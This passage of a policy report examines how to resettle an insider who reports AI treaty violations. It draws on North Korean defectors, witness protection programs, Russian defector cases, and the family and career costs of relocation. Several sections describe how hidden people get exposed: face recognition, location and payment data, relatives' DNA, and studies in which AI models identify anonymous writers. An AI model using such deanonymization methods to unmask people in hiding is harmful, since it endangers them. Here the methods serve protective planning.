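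Most payments are far smaller. In 2022 the government paid 64 people a total of 398 million won (The Korea Times, 2023). One person received 148 million, and the other 63 received an average of about 4 million, or roughly $3,100. Even the maximum reward is only about 17 months of the median pay that Ganz and Koch give for engineers at Anthropic. A reward of this size might help a cooling engineer at a state company start again, but it would hardly persuade a senior AI researcher to leave.

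The intelligence service can keep its most valuable defectors in its own safe houses instead of sending them to Hanawon, and it has given some of them jobs. Thae Yong-ho, North Korea's deputy ambassador in London, defected in 2016 and worked at the Institute for National Security Strategy, a research institute attached to the service, before winning a seat in parliament in 2020. Such jobs let defectors use their expertise, an opportunity the CIA did not offer the professors and doctors who could not practice in America.

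It also makes the defector dependent on the service's goodwill. Hwang Jang-yop, a senior party official who defected in 1997, worked at an earlier institute of the same kind. In 2000 he complained that the service was stopping him from speaking publicly while the government sought better relations with the North. A person who reported AI violations and then worked for the agency that used their evidence would find it just as hard to criticize that agency.

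### Whether rewards invite exaggeration

Paying defectors more for more valuable secrets gives them a reason to exaggerate. Ji's *S. Korean payouts for classified N. Korean intel quadrupled since last year* reports that average payments more than quadrupled after the 2017 increase. That could be due to exaggeration, better information, higher prices or a few unusually large awards, and the average alone doesn't show which. Fame and book sales create a similar temptation. Shin Dong-hyuk, whose account of growing up in a prison camp became an international bestseller, admitted in 2015 that parts of it were wrong.

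By law, the size of a reward depends on the practical value of what the person provides, so officials have to assess that value before they pay. Interrogators question people separately and compare their answers with satellite images and with the accounts of earlier arrivals from the same town or army unit. This works well when hundreds of people know the same place, but much less well when a diplomat says he overheard something in a room with two other people.

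Falling arrivals have made the comparison harder. Only about 40 people both escaped the North and reached the South between September 2023 and December 2025, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘압록·두만강 탈북’ 옛말*. Most other recent arrivals had left the North years earlier, lived in China since, and knew little about current conditions there. James Heenan, who represents the UN human rights office in Seoul, said in CNA's *Defections from North Korea fall further as regime tightens grip*, "Without information, we can't assess what is going on."

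The engineer's main claim would be easier to check, because inspectors could visit the building. But if a program paid only after an inspection, she could receive nothing if her government moved the chips before the inspectors arrived. South Korea limits this risk by keeping rewards separate from the housing and grants that every protected arrival receives.

### How defectors fare

The Korea Hana Foundation, a public body that supports defectors, surveys them every year. In 2025 their employment rate was 61.3%, up from 44.9% in 2008. Their unemployment rate was 5.4%, nearly double the national rate of 2.8%.

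North Korean defectors tend to have worse jobs than other workers in South Korea. In the Korea Hana Foundation's 2023 survey of about 2,500 defectors, average pay was roughly 2.46 million won a month ($1,900), about 18% below the average for all South Korean employees. They had been in their current jobs for about three years, around half the national average. Even so, nearly four in five said they were satisfied with life in the South. The survey probably misses some of the unhappiest defectors, because it cannot easily reach those who have emigrated or cut contact.

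The share of defectors receiving basic living benefits fell from 54.8% in 2008 to 25.3% in 2015, but was still 23.4% in 2025. Many newcomers are older, ill or raising children alone, and training bonuses do little for those who cannot work.

These averages poorly predict how an AI engineer would fare. Of the 34,536 people in the ministry's occupational figures, only 792 had worked in a profession, and about 7% had been to university. The engineer would start out better qualified than most of them but have much more to lose.

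### Returns to the North

The government had confirmed about 30 returns to the North in the decade to early 2022, roughly one for every thousand arrivals. One man climbed the border fence back into the North on January 1, 2022, about a year after he had defected. He had been receiving the full range of help with housing, medical care, living costs and work, according to The Asia Business Daily. Good support evidently cannot keep everyone, as Kamel and Amiri also went home after finding refuge.

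The true number of returns may be higher. A defector with a South Korean passport can fly to China and cross into North Korea from there, and the government may learn of it only if relatives report it or the person appears on North Korean television. The ministry's figures on where defectors live cover 31,541 people, about 3,000 fewer than have arrived. Those not covered include people who have died, emigrated or no longer have a known address. Most of them probably did not go back, but some could have done so unnoticed.

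The count also does not include failed attempts. In November 2026, soldiers stopped a woman in her thirties who was heading for the border fence (Park, 2026, *North Korean defector apprehended while moving toward inter-Korean border fence*).

### Yi Han-yong and Hwang Jang-yop

Yi Han-yong, a nephew of Kim Jong Il's partner Song Hye-rim, defected to South Korea through Switzerland in 1982. He changed his name, had plastic surgery, and lived quietly for years. In 1996, after his business failed, he published a memoir about the ruling family. Gunmen shot him outside an apartment near Seoul on February 15, 1997, and he died ten days later.

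The gunmen escaped, but a North Korean spy arrested later that year said that agents from the North had carried out the killing. Yi had made himself a target by publishing, but the gunmen still had to find him. They reportedly did so through a private inquiry agency that got his details, apparently including his address, from the police. South Korean courts later held the state partly liable for his death.

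Hwang, who had helped write North Korea's official ideology, was a more obvious target. He walked into the South Korean consulate in Beijing three days before the attack on Yi. In April 2010, South Korea announced the arrest of two North Korean officers who had come through China and Thailand posing as ordinary defectors, with orders to kill him. Interrogators had discovered during screening that their cover stories were false. A court sentenced each man to ten years in prison. Hwang, who had guards at all times, died that October at 87, apparently of natural causes.

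Guards and screening protected Hwang, but few governments would pay to give every family the same protection. Other defectors depend on their personal details staying secret. In 2018, hackers stole the names and addresses of 997 defectors from a Hana Center computer. More recently, an employee of a nonprofit launched a balloon toward the North carrying the personal data of 131 defectors, according to *Nonprofit fined after defector data found in balloon launched toward North Korea* (Kim, 2026). The regulator fined the nonprofit 7 million won, about $41 for each person exposed.

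### What another country could not copy

Citizenship is the hardest part of South Korea's program to reproduce. As a citizen, a defector can normally stay in the country even after falling out with the police or proving useless to the intelligence service. Any other host country would have to create that security by law, for example by giving an engineer who reports AI violations permanent residence that does not depend on staying in a protection program.

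Defectors also share a language with their hosts, which saves them years of study. Even so, one told Asia Today that the way he spoke made him feel like an outsider and kept him from getting a decent job. The engineer's family might have to learn a new language and could then have the same trouble because of their accents.

South Korea also has a political reason to welcome people who bring nothing, because each arrival supports its claim to be the legitimate government of all Koreans. A country asked to shelter someone who reported AI violations would gain much less and might anger a powerful trading partner. South Korea's enthusiasm for defectors varies with its policy toward the North, as the cases of Hwang and the two fishermen show. In 2026 the government replaced the official word for defectors with one meaning people whose hometown is in the north, partly because the unification minister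 disliked the sound of the old term. Some defectors objected that they needed better support more than a new name.

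## How long a new identity lasts against biometric and data searches

When Yi Han-yong went into hiding in South Korea in 1982, nobody could search millions of photographs for his face or buy a record of where his phone had been. A family that changes its name today has to stay hidden from such searches for decades as they improve.

### Building a past

A program can give the engineer from the hidden data center a genuine passport and tax number in her new name more easily than it can give her a personal history. Most 45-year-olds have two decades of records from lenders, landlords and employers, and a bank that finds none for her may refuse her a mortgage or suspect fraud. Her children need school transcripts in their new names, and a school office has to be ready to answer questions about them. If she claims an earlier job, someone must confirm it when an employer calls. An invented résumé,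 like the one the CIA gave John Doe, can fail if an interviewer knows the company.

A cover story close to the truth is easier to maintain. If the engineer says she immigrated recently, she can explain her accent and her empty credit file. But the story also makes her easier to find for anyone who knows which country she left and is searching recent arrivals.

People searching for a relocated person will look for something that her old and new lives have in common. She can replace her passport, but she keeps her face, fingerprints, relatives and many of her habits.

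### Faces and fingerprints

A defector's home government has her passport photograph and probably her fingerprints, and other governments may have both. In October 2025 the European Union began recording the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the bloc, and it normally keeps the records for three years. Suppose she attended a conference in Berlin under her old name and flies to Madrid two years later under her new one. Her fingerprints would match those from the first visit, and the border officer would see one woman with two names, which usually means fraud. Even a well-meaning officer could expose her by asking her old country's consulate about the mismatch.

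Aging and sunglasses no longer offer much protection from face recognition. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes a test that a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, ran on his own pictures. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people, then searched it with other photographs of himself. Leading algorithms ranked the portrait first for pictures taken as late as 2021, and for one in full profile. Most of these algorithms still failed on the same few pictures. The remaining errors come mainly from very poor images, long-term aging, injury and the changing faces of children.

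In 2018, NIST measured error rates below 0.2% for good portraits in galleries of that size, but for at least 10% of images a person still had to choose among the candidates. By 2024, software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people who were in the gallery, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). At that setting, about one in 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the gallery produced a false match.

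Newer results look better, though they come largely from the companies that make the software. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* reports that one American company's software missed just under 0.001% of matches when NIST compared border photographs with 1.6 million faces in 2025. The true figure may be 0.1%, because NIST often states these rates as fractions rather than percentages. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, announced top results in a later round.

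False matches would not protect the engineer for long. Grother charts progress in face recognition at a setting that wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers. At that rate, comparing her old passport photograph with 10 million strangers would produce about ten false matches, few enough for an investigator to check by hand. There would be more if many of the strangers shared her sex, age and ancestry.

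Her government first needs pictures of those strangers. Commercial websites now let anyone search for a face among photographs from the open web, so a program has to keep new pictures of her offline, including off the company's staff page and out of a neighbor's public wedding album. Old photographs of her children will become less useful as their faces change, but the children are also the most likely to post new ones.

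### Phones, payments and relatives' DNA

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. In a 2015 experiment with payment records, four card transactions identified the cardholder 90% of the time.

These figures overstate the danger to someone who has moved and replaced everything. A record can be unique without having a name attached, and the engineer's new phone has never been to her old home. The danger comes from any event that links her old identity to her new one. If her phone is on when she meets her parents in a third country, anyone watching the parents can trace it to her new address.

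Data brokers, which compile and sell personal information, create similar links without looking for her. If her daughter uses an old email address to buy shoes, a broker may put the old and new names in the same record.

Relatives' DNA can also expose a new identity. The geneticist Yaniv Erlich and his colleagues estimated in 2018 that about 60% of Americans of European descent would have a third cousin or closer relative in a genealogy database of 1.3 million people. If a relocated engineer's son takes a DNA test, the website could show his new name to an aunt who stayed behind. A program can ask the family to avoid such tests, but it would have to keep asking after the children grow up, and eventually ask the grandchildren.

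### Writing and coding style

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes pasting unpublished drafts into Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The model named her as the author. Snippets of 150 words were enough, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). Another journalist got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, though this is a weaker test because the book may have been in the model's training data. Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. The cooling engineer might therefore be safe from this method, but an AI researcher with ten papers and a blog would not be.

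Personal details can identify a writer even when writing style does not. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles. The researchers removed names and links, then had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent correctly named 226 (67%), and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These people had never tried to hide, so they were easier to find than most.

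In an experiment closer to the engineer's situation, the same researchers split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later profile, at least a year apart, and had language models match them among 10,000 candidates. The models linked about a third of the users while keeping 99% of their matches correct. Someone who abandons an account at departure and opens another a year later could be just as easy to link if she writes about the same interests. Writing more also raises the risk. In a separate test on film discussions, the models linked 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

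Removing names from a text does little to stop AI systems from identifying the person it describes. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, and the best AI systems identified the person in 47% to 48% of them. When they masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews that the systems could identify, at least one system still succeeded on 85% of the sample. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy by half, although several systems dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. This suggests that giving a relocated person a full cover story would protect her better than telling her to be vague.

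Chatbot conversations can also expose a new identity if the company holds a history under the old name. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, matched anonymous conversations to earlier ones by comparing their content and style. They correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers who used coding assistants, but for at most about 10% of general chatbot users. To reach those rates, they accepted a false match for up to one outsider in ten. Rewriting the text with software did little to prevent matches. An engineer who fled a government with access to a chatbot company's records should also stop using that company's products.

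Programmers also have recognizable habits in their code. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave language models one code sample from each of 500 C++ programmers and asked them to identify who wrote other samples. The models were up to 65% accurate. For 686 Java programmers, accuracy was 68.7%. The study used models from 2024, so current ones may do better.

Identifying an author without a list of candidates is still much harder than choosing from one. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) first let models guess freely who had written a scientific abstract, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyze, so it gave them five candidates instead. But the engineer's government already knows whom it is looking for and only has to decide whether a particular text is hers.

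### The 2025 audit of the FBI

The people who protect a source also leave traces. The FBI uses the term "ubiquitous technical surveillance" for the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people with things, events or places. It sorts the data into five groups: images and physical surveillance, electronic signals, payments, travel records and online activity. The Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) reports that this surveillance has already endangered FBI sources and that some FBI and CIA officials consider the threat "existential".

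In 2018 a hacker working for a Mexican drug cartel watched the US embassy in Mexico City and identified an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain call records and locations, then tracked the official through the city's cameras to see who they met. According to the FBI agent on the case, the cartel used the information to intimidate potential sources and witnesses, and killed some of them. The official's phone could have exposed these people even if they were careful with their own. In the same way, a protection officer who takes one phone on visits to three hidden families creates a link to all of them.

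The inspector general had told the FBI in December 2022 that its response was "disjointed and inconsistent". The FBI then placed the threat in its highest category of risk and formed a team of senior officials. But the team could show auditors only a one-page analysis of weaknesses, which seemed to ignore most of the problems identified in a much more detailed study by the FBI's own counterintelligence division. In reply, the FBI described the page as only an outline and said it was documenting how the team had considered the study.

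The inspector general recommended that the FBI include every known weakness in its final plan, give named officials the power to carry out its strategy, decide who is in charge after a breach, and assess whether it can offer advanced training to more staff. The FBI neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised corrective action. Lawfare, a website on national security law, argued in a commentary on the audit that the FBI had not learned from the loss of informants in Beirut in 2011. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Department of Justice's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* extends the inquiry to the whole department, which includes the Marshals Service.

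The recommendation about breaches applies to relocation. If hackers steal a school's or an insurer's records, someone must have the authority to move an affected family that night, without waiting for several offices to agree.

### Four Russian defectors

Sergei Skripal, a Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, reached England in a 2010 prisoner exchange. He lived and bought a house in Salisbury under his own name. In March 2018 Russian agents put a nerve agent on his front door handle. He and his daughter Yulia survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after handling the perfume bottle that had contained the poison. Skripal told a British public inquiry that he had declined officials' offer of a new name. In 2025 the inquiry found that only a complete change of identity and a break with old acquaintances could have prevented the attack, but that the known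 risk had not justified such a drastic step. According to the British government, Russian hackers had also targeted Yulia's email, though Skripal's address was never well hidden.

Alexander Poteyev, a Russian foreign intelligence officer, had exposed the ten Russian agents whom America gave up in that exchange. He settled near Miami, where he got a fishing license and registered to vote under his real name. In 2020 a Mexican scientist working for a Russian official went to an apartment complex to find the car of an American government source, whom press reports identify as Poteyev. A security guard became suspicious when the scientist followed another car through the gate. American officers arrested the scientist as he tried to leave the country, and he later pleaded guilty.

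Oleg Smolenkov, a Kremlin aide, disappeared with his family during a holiday in Montenegro in 2017, after American officials brought him out. The family bought a house in Virginia the following year, using their own names in the public property records. In September 2019 American journalists reported that the CIA had extracted a senior Russian source. A Russian newspaper identified the source as Smolenkov, and reporters soon came to the house, but the family had already left.

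Maxim Kuzminov flew a Russian military helicopter to Ukraine in August 2023, appeared at a press conference and received Ukrainian papers under a new name. He then moved to the Spanish coast against the advice of Ukrainian officials, who said he later invited a former girlfriend to visit. Gunmen killed him there in February 2024, about five months after the press conference. Spanish officials suspected Russia, but no court appears to have established who sent the killers or how they found him.

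| | New name? | Likeliest means of exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skripal | No, he declined one | Behavior: lived openly | Survived poisoning |
| Poteyev | No, at least in Florida records | Behavior: license and voter registration in his own name, in searchable records | Scientist located his car; no attack |
| Smolenkov | No | A press leak, then a house deed in his own name | Family moved again |
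| Kuzminov | Yes | Probably behavior: contact with his old life after showing his face on television | Killed |

Face recognition had no known role in any of these cases, and ordinary public records were enough in two of them. But intelligence services do not disclose their methods, so technology may have contributed more than is publicly known. Three of the four cases also provide little evidence about how long a new identity lasts, because the people involved never used one.

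### A survival calculation

If a person with a new identity has a 2% chance of exposure each year, the chance of staying hidden is 82% over ten years (0.98¹⁰) and 55% over thirty. The risk rises with each additional family member, since finding one usually reveals the rest.

| People at independent risk | Still hidden after 10 years | Still hidden after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 82% | 55% |
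| Four | 45% | 9% |
| Six, as in the engineer's household | 30% | 3% |

The 2% is invented, because no program publishes a rate. The risks are also not fully independent. If the only danger were a leaked file that exposed everyone at once, the family of four would have the same 82% chance as one person. The true figure probably lies between 45% and 82%, because some dangers are shared and others, such as a teenager's social media account, are not. If the risks were fully independent, each member's yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.5% for the family to reach 82%. Training only the engineer would therefore leave most of the risk in place.

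The yearly risk also changes. It may be highest at first, when her government is searching hardest and the family is homesick. The government may lose interest later, but by the twentieth year better software could make a photograph taken in the second year dangerous. Exposure does not always lead to an attack, as Smolenkov's family found, so a program that notices it quickly can still move people.

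### Countermeasures

A host state can mark the engineer's old border records so that a match alerts a small protection unit instead of the officer at the desk. This only works in states that agree to cooperate. Together the marks also form a list of hidden people, so few officials should be able to see or search for them. It is safest for her to avoid any country that won't cooperate, at least until it has deleted her old records.

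Removing information from data brokers is cheap and worth doing, but it is never finished, because brokers keep collecting new information from purchases and public records. California residents can now send a single deletion request to every broker registered in the state, but the request has to include some of the details that the family wants to hide. Keeping those details out of the records is better. A trust could have held Smolenkov's house, for example, and many American states let people in danger use a substitute mailing address.

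A 2024 American law forbids data brokers to sell or give sensitive data about people living in the United States to Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. It covers precise location and government identity numbers, but does not expressly list home addresses. A Justice Department rule that took effect in 2025 targets bulk sales. For precise location, it generally applies only to data on more than 1,000 devices, so a purchase of data about one family would usually fall below the threshold. Both measures make buying data harder, but a hostile intelligence service can use a front company in another country or steal the data.

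AI companies can instruct their models not to identify people. In Wen and Li's tests, such an instruction cut accuracy from 75% to 22%, but the system had already found the name in 37% of the responses that withheld it. Governments can also avoid these restrictions by running their own copies of open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Two of the five most accurate systems in the tests were open-weight.

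Protection staff need rules for their own devices. *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (2025), from MS-ISAC, a US cybersecurity center for state and local governments, responds to the FBI audit with recommendations on phones, radios and online habits. Its list of risks includes Bluetooth devices, which a protection officer could easily forget in a car.

The alternative is to live under one's own name with guards, as Hwang Jang-yop did in Seoul. This suits people whose faces are already well known, and it would let the engineer keep using her degrees. But keeping two guards on duty at all hours takes about ten officers, allowing for weekends and leave. If each officer costs $150,000 a year, protecting one household would cost $1.5 million a year, and the guards may not be with every child at school.

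Living openly without guards makes sense for a defector only if her government would jail her at home but would not send anyone after her abroad. Officials can misjudge this, as they did with Skripal. A family that starts under a new name can return to the old one if the danger fades, whereas a family that has lived openly would have to move again before it could hide.

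## The psychological, family and career costs of relocation

A relocated family can stay hidden for decades and still be lonely or poor. Few researchers have measured how often this happens, because they can usually reach relocated people only through the officials who hide them.

### Relocated witnesses in Scotland

Strathclyde Police, the force that covered Glasgow, set up a witness protection unit in 1996. *Making it safe to speak* (Fyfe and McKay, 1999) examined the unit's first two years. Police recorded 37 cases with a high or very high threat, and the unit permanently relocated 24 witnesses and their families in 14 of them. Officers secretly brought relocated witnesses back to Scotland for the interviews, according to The Independent.

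Most of these witnesses said they would not have testified without the program. Moving eased their immediate fear, and one now felt able to go out and chat with shopkeepers. But they had little contact with friends and relatives, and some had lost their livelihoods. One said, "We were financially ruined." The unit found each family a permanent home as good as the old one, but it could not help with long-term problems such as a lost career.

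In most of the other 23 cases, the witnesses did not want to leave. Fyfe and McKay also interviewed people who had received less serious threats and stayed in their homes. One was so frightened that the family went out only to shop. The threat caused that fear, whereas moving separated the relocated witnesses from their friends.

Researchers cannot measure the harm of relocation just by comparing witnesses who moved with those who stayed, because the choice was partly the witnesses' own. People with close families and good jobs had more reason to refuse, and relocation might have hurt them more than it hurt the people who agreed to go.

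### The American survey

Montanino (1987), in *The Federal Witness Security Program*, surveyed 175 adults from households that had entered the American program between 1978 and 1983, many more than the 24 participants in his earlier study, *Protecting the Federal Witness* (1984). The Marshals delivered the questionnaires by hand and collected them in sealed envelopes. They would not use the mail because neighbors had found discarded forms from an earlier congressional survey, which had forced some witnesses to move again.

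About 70% of respondents said that adjusting to a new name had not caused serious problems, and 86% liked the name. But the Marshals estimated that 95% of witnesses had been involved in crime, and many were glad to lose their old reputations. Among witnesses, 70% felt that the new name fitted their self-image, compared with 40% of the other adults, who were mostly wives and girlfriends. The engineer has a good reputation to lose, so her experience might be closer to that of the other adults.

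The survey missed everyone who had already left the program. By 1983, 44% of the households that had joined since 1978 had left, and the rate was 51% among people who had entered alone. Some may have left because they were miserable, and others because they had settled well and no longer needed help. About 40% of the people who received the questionnaire did not complete it, and those who did returned it to the agency that protected them. The true level of distress could be higher or lower than the survey found.

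Only about nine respondents had four or more dependents with them. The engineer would bring five people, so the survey is a poor guide to how her household would cope.

Feelings of alienation tended to fade with time, but dislike of the new name grew. Montanino thought the dislike grew because people who stayed longer had moved more often, and a move after a security breach usually meant another name. Ten percent of those who had moved once disliked their new name, compared with 40% of those who had moved six times.

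### Trauma from before the move

Many North Korean defectors were traumatized before they reached the South. In *Status of human rights violations and trauma among North Korean defectors*, a 2025 study, defectors described starvation, public executions, prison camps and frightening escapes. They still had nightmares and distrusted other people, and some struggled to keep jobs because they were in pain or afraid to go outside. Moving may have made daily life harder for those who feared strangers, though it did not cause the original trauma.

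*Older Age and Depression as the Risk Factors for Hypertension Among North Korean Defectors* (Chu, Kim and Kim, 2024) assessed 449 people for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and linked depression to high blood pressure. An assessment made after arrival in South Korea cannot show whether the depression began in the North, during the escape or in the South.

Comparing defectors with their new neighbors doesn't show how much of their mental illness relocation caused. *Mental Health Status of North Korean Refugee Adolescents Living in South Korea* (2025) compares them with South Korean adolescents, who have not gone hungry or fled across a border. It also cites worldwide estimates that 22.7% of refugee children and adolescents have PTSD and 14.3% have depression, but some of these young people would have been ill even if they had stayed at home. It would be better to compare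 defectors with people who faced the same dangers and did not leave, but nobody can survey those people freely in North Korea.

The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) studied witnesses who mostly had not gone into hiding abroad. For *Echoes of Testimonies*, its staff interviewed 253 men and 47 women living in Bosnia, Croatia, Kosovo or Serbia between 2013 and 2015, and the University of North Texas analyzed the answers. According to the ICTY, most of the witnesses had suffered severe emotional or physical trauma during the war. King and Meernik (2019) used the same interviews in *The Burden of Bearing Witness* to study what made witnesses resilient. The survey can help explain the effects of testifying, but it provides almost no evidence about the effects of relocation.

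People with bodyguards are another useful comparison, because they usually keep their names and jobs. The Dutch National Coordinator for Counterterrorism's *Psychosocial effects of threat and protection* covers politicians and other threatened people, and starts from the observation that protection itself can disrupt a person's life. If people with bodyguards become as anxious as relocated witnesses, relocation is probably not the main cause of the witnesses' anxiety.

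A program could learn more about the effects of relocation by assessing each family member on arrival and every year afterward. An engineer may arrive exhausted after months of secretly taking photographs, and without the first assessment, staff couldn't tell whether the move had worsened her health.

### Partners and children

The engineer's partner would lose as much as she would, without having chosen to report anything. One woman in Montanino's survey had to change her parents' names as well as her own, and felt that she was denying her parentage. Another was pregnant when she moved, and no relative or old friend had ever seen her child.

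Relocated people struggle to make new friends because ordinary questions, such as where they come from, are hard to answer. One man named a place he had picked at random, but the people he told knew it and wanted to talk about its restaurants. After relocating, 34% of respondents had lost social activities with friends and 20% had gained them.

Children have to tell the same lies, often before they understand why. One girl forgot how to spell her new surname on her first day at school. Her mother said the children thought the new name was dishonest and had stopped telling her the truth about many things.

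Raymond Duff, a doctor whom Montanino consulted, believed that young children usually adjust about as well as their parents do. He expected more trouble later, when they began to ask why they had no grandparents to visit. He recommended telling them the truth as often as possible, but worried that teenagers who knew the truth might go looking for relatives. This was his professional opinion, not a study finding.

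The engineer's children are already at school and know their grandparents, so their parents cannot hide the move from them. The family needs a short cover story that the younger child can remember, and a safe person with whom both children can talk about what really happened.

### Franz v. United States

Relocation can also separate children from a parent who stays behind. William Franz and his wife, Catherine, had three children and divorced in 1976. He had visiting rights and used them regularly. Catherine later entered the American program with the children and her new husband, Charles Allen, a confessed contract killer who had agreed to testify against organized crime leaders in Philadelphia. Nobody told Franz, who said the children had disappeared in February 1978, though government records gave the date as February 1979.

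Franz wrote to the Marshals, who passed his letters to Catherine. They acknowledged that they could arrange secret visits without endangering anyone, but refused to unless she agreed. He sued in 1981, and a trial judge dismissed the case.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived Franz's lawsuit in *William Franz, et al., Appellants, v. United States of America, et al* (1983). Assuming that Franz's account was true, the judges held that the government had violated his and his children's constitutional right to one another's company. Officials had given him no hearing, had not shown why ending all contact was necessary, and had ignored a safe alternative.

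The judges suggested an informal, secret meeting before admission, perhaps with a neutral arbiter, though in an emergency it could follow the move. They did not decide what should happen if a witness was essential and any contact with the other parent would put lives at risk. Judge Robert Bork dissented in part.

The case then returned to the trial court, the US District Court for the District of Columbia. In *Franz v. United States* (1984), it dismissed claims for damages against two officials because the law had not been clear when they acted. Franz's case against the government continued. One of the officials was Gerald Shur, the program's founder. According to openparliament.ca, he later told Canadian legislators that the program arranged visits in which marshals accompanied children to neutral places such as Disneyland.

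In 1984 Congress added child custody rules to the witness protection chapter of the U.S. Code (2008). Officials must check custody and visiting orders before relocating a child. The government pays for secure visits between the child and the parent who stays behind, normally up to 12 visits or 30 days a year.

Other parents have sued. Robert Salmeron won a $100,000 settlement after the program hid his son and daughter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Whose Children Were Hidden Awarded $100,000*. In *Garmhausen v. Holder* (2010), in the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York, a father and two grandparents were still seeking a child they believed was in the program.

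The court's solution would be dangerous for someone fleeing a government. Suppose the engineer's partner had a son from an earlier marriage. A hearing before departure would warn the boy's other parent, who might call the police or be questioned by them. The hearing would therefore have to wait until the family was abroad, and even then the security service could follow the other parent to any visit. If officials could not make visits safe, they might have to tell the couple before departure that the boy could not come.

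### What a technical specialist loses

Gary Haak, a relocated witness whom Montanino quotes, had finished high school and earned some college credits. He said that under his new name he was "a man who never went to school." An AI specialist who took a new name would lose many more educational credentials than Haak did.

If an employer checks a relocated researcher's degree, the university will have a record only under her old name. Her papers name her and her co-authors, so she cannot list them without revealing who she is. She also has to abandon her old code, and her programming style might identify her even in new work. Asking a former manager for a reference would reveal where she was applying. At 45, she could end up competing with recent graduates for entry-level jobs.

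A university could reissue a relocated witness's diploma in her new name, but it would also have to change its register, or employers who checked would find no record of her. Her university may answer to the government she fled, so a university in the host state could instead examine her old record in secret and issue its own certificate. No public account appears to describe a witness program that does this. It would work better for a bachelor's degree than for a doctorate, since an interviewer may ask to see her thesis.

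The few companies that train the most advanced AI models hire from one another, so a relocated employee who applies to one of them might meet a former colleague at the interview. The Marshals had a similar problem with witnesses whose skills were useful only in industries that organized crime had infiltrated. A cooling engineer has more options, because hospitals and food warehouses also need cooling. But the location has to suit the trade, and Montanino gives the example of a steam fitter sent to live in a desert.

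An engineer who earned $150,000 a year and can find work only as a technician at $60,000 loses $90,000 a year, or $1.35 million over 15 years. Most programs offer far less than that.

| Program | Money | Work and training | Old qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| US witness program | Living costs until the household can support itself | Help finding one job | No false school or work records, under its 1980s rules |
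| CIA resettlement | A stipend, sometimes for life | Help finding work, rarely like the old job | An invented résumé in John Doe's case |
| Strathclyde, 1996–98 | Witnesses should be neither better nor worse off | Long-term career help was outside its scope | Unclear |
| Italy, innocent witnesses | The state tries to preserve the family's living standard | Possible job in public administration | Unclear |
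| South Korea | Basic grant and housing subsidy | Training bonuses and matched savings | A legal procedure for recognizing Northern degrees |

In the 1980s the Marshals expected witnesses to find work within 60 days of their permanent move. The agency would look for one job that matched the witness's old job in type, prestige or pay, and would stop the witness's living allowance if they refused it. But only 38% of Montanino's respondents were working, after an average of 27 months in the program. That figure probably understates how many witnesses found work, because the sample includes partners and witnesses busy with trials, and people who could support themselves may already have left the program.

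Retraining, for example through a two-year master's degree, would give the engineer a genuine record in her new name and teachers who could recommend her. It would cost her two years' pay, and she would still have to hide how much she already knew. A government laboratory could be a better employer, because a few cleared officials could check her old record and she could do work that nobody expected her to publish.

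Generous support can make a witness look paid to testify. Defense lawyers in Scotland asked relocated witnesses whether the help was a reward for testifying. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service (2024) welcomed a review that found no evidence of "purchased" statements in ten years of negotiations over protection. A program can defend payments more easily if it bases them on the witness's lost salary.

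### What helps, and how strong the evidence is

No controlled study appears to have tested any way of making relocation easier, so the argument for preparing families comes from problems in moves made without preparation. American witnesses typically had little time to plan. Most relocated Scottish witnesses disliked their temporary housing, which was often the unit's largest expense. Having a permanent home ready would spare a family one move and might save money. The engineer's children probably can't know about the move in advance, because one remark at school could stop the departure. Most of their preparation therefore has to happen after they arrive.

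There is good reason to offer therapy to people with depression or PTSD, but little evidence about how well it works for people in hiding. A patient who has to conceal her past cannot speak freely unless the therapist is cleared to hear it, and such a therapist may be hard to find. Fyfe told Canadian legislators that some health and housing staff feared that helping people in hiding would put them at risk too, according to openparliament.ca.

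In Canada, a local coordinator helps each relocated witness, who can also call a covert number at any hour. The coordinator does less as the witness becomes self-sufficient, according to other testimony on openparliament.ca. Reducing help over time suits most practical problems, which are worst in the first months. But if Duff was right about children, some families will need more help ten years later, when a child starts asking about grandparents.

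Witnesses make the strongest case for safe contact with relatives. One in Scotland said that being unable to see family "tears me to pieces." The Marshals have forwarded mail and arranged secret visits, but nobody seems to have compared families with and without such contact.

The evidence for giving people a choice of destination is also indirect. Montanino's respondents had a say in their new names, and most liked the names. People who stopped going to church after they moved were more distressed about relocation (a correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link). Losing a congregation may have caused the distress, or distressed people may have stopped going out. A program can still ask what each family member would miss most, then offer two or three safe cities that have it.

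## Inspectors' powers to move insiders abroad, and what AI treaty drafts propose

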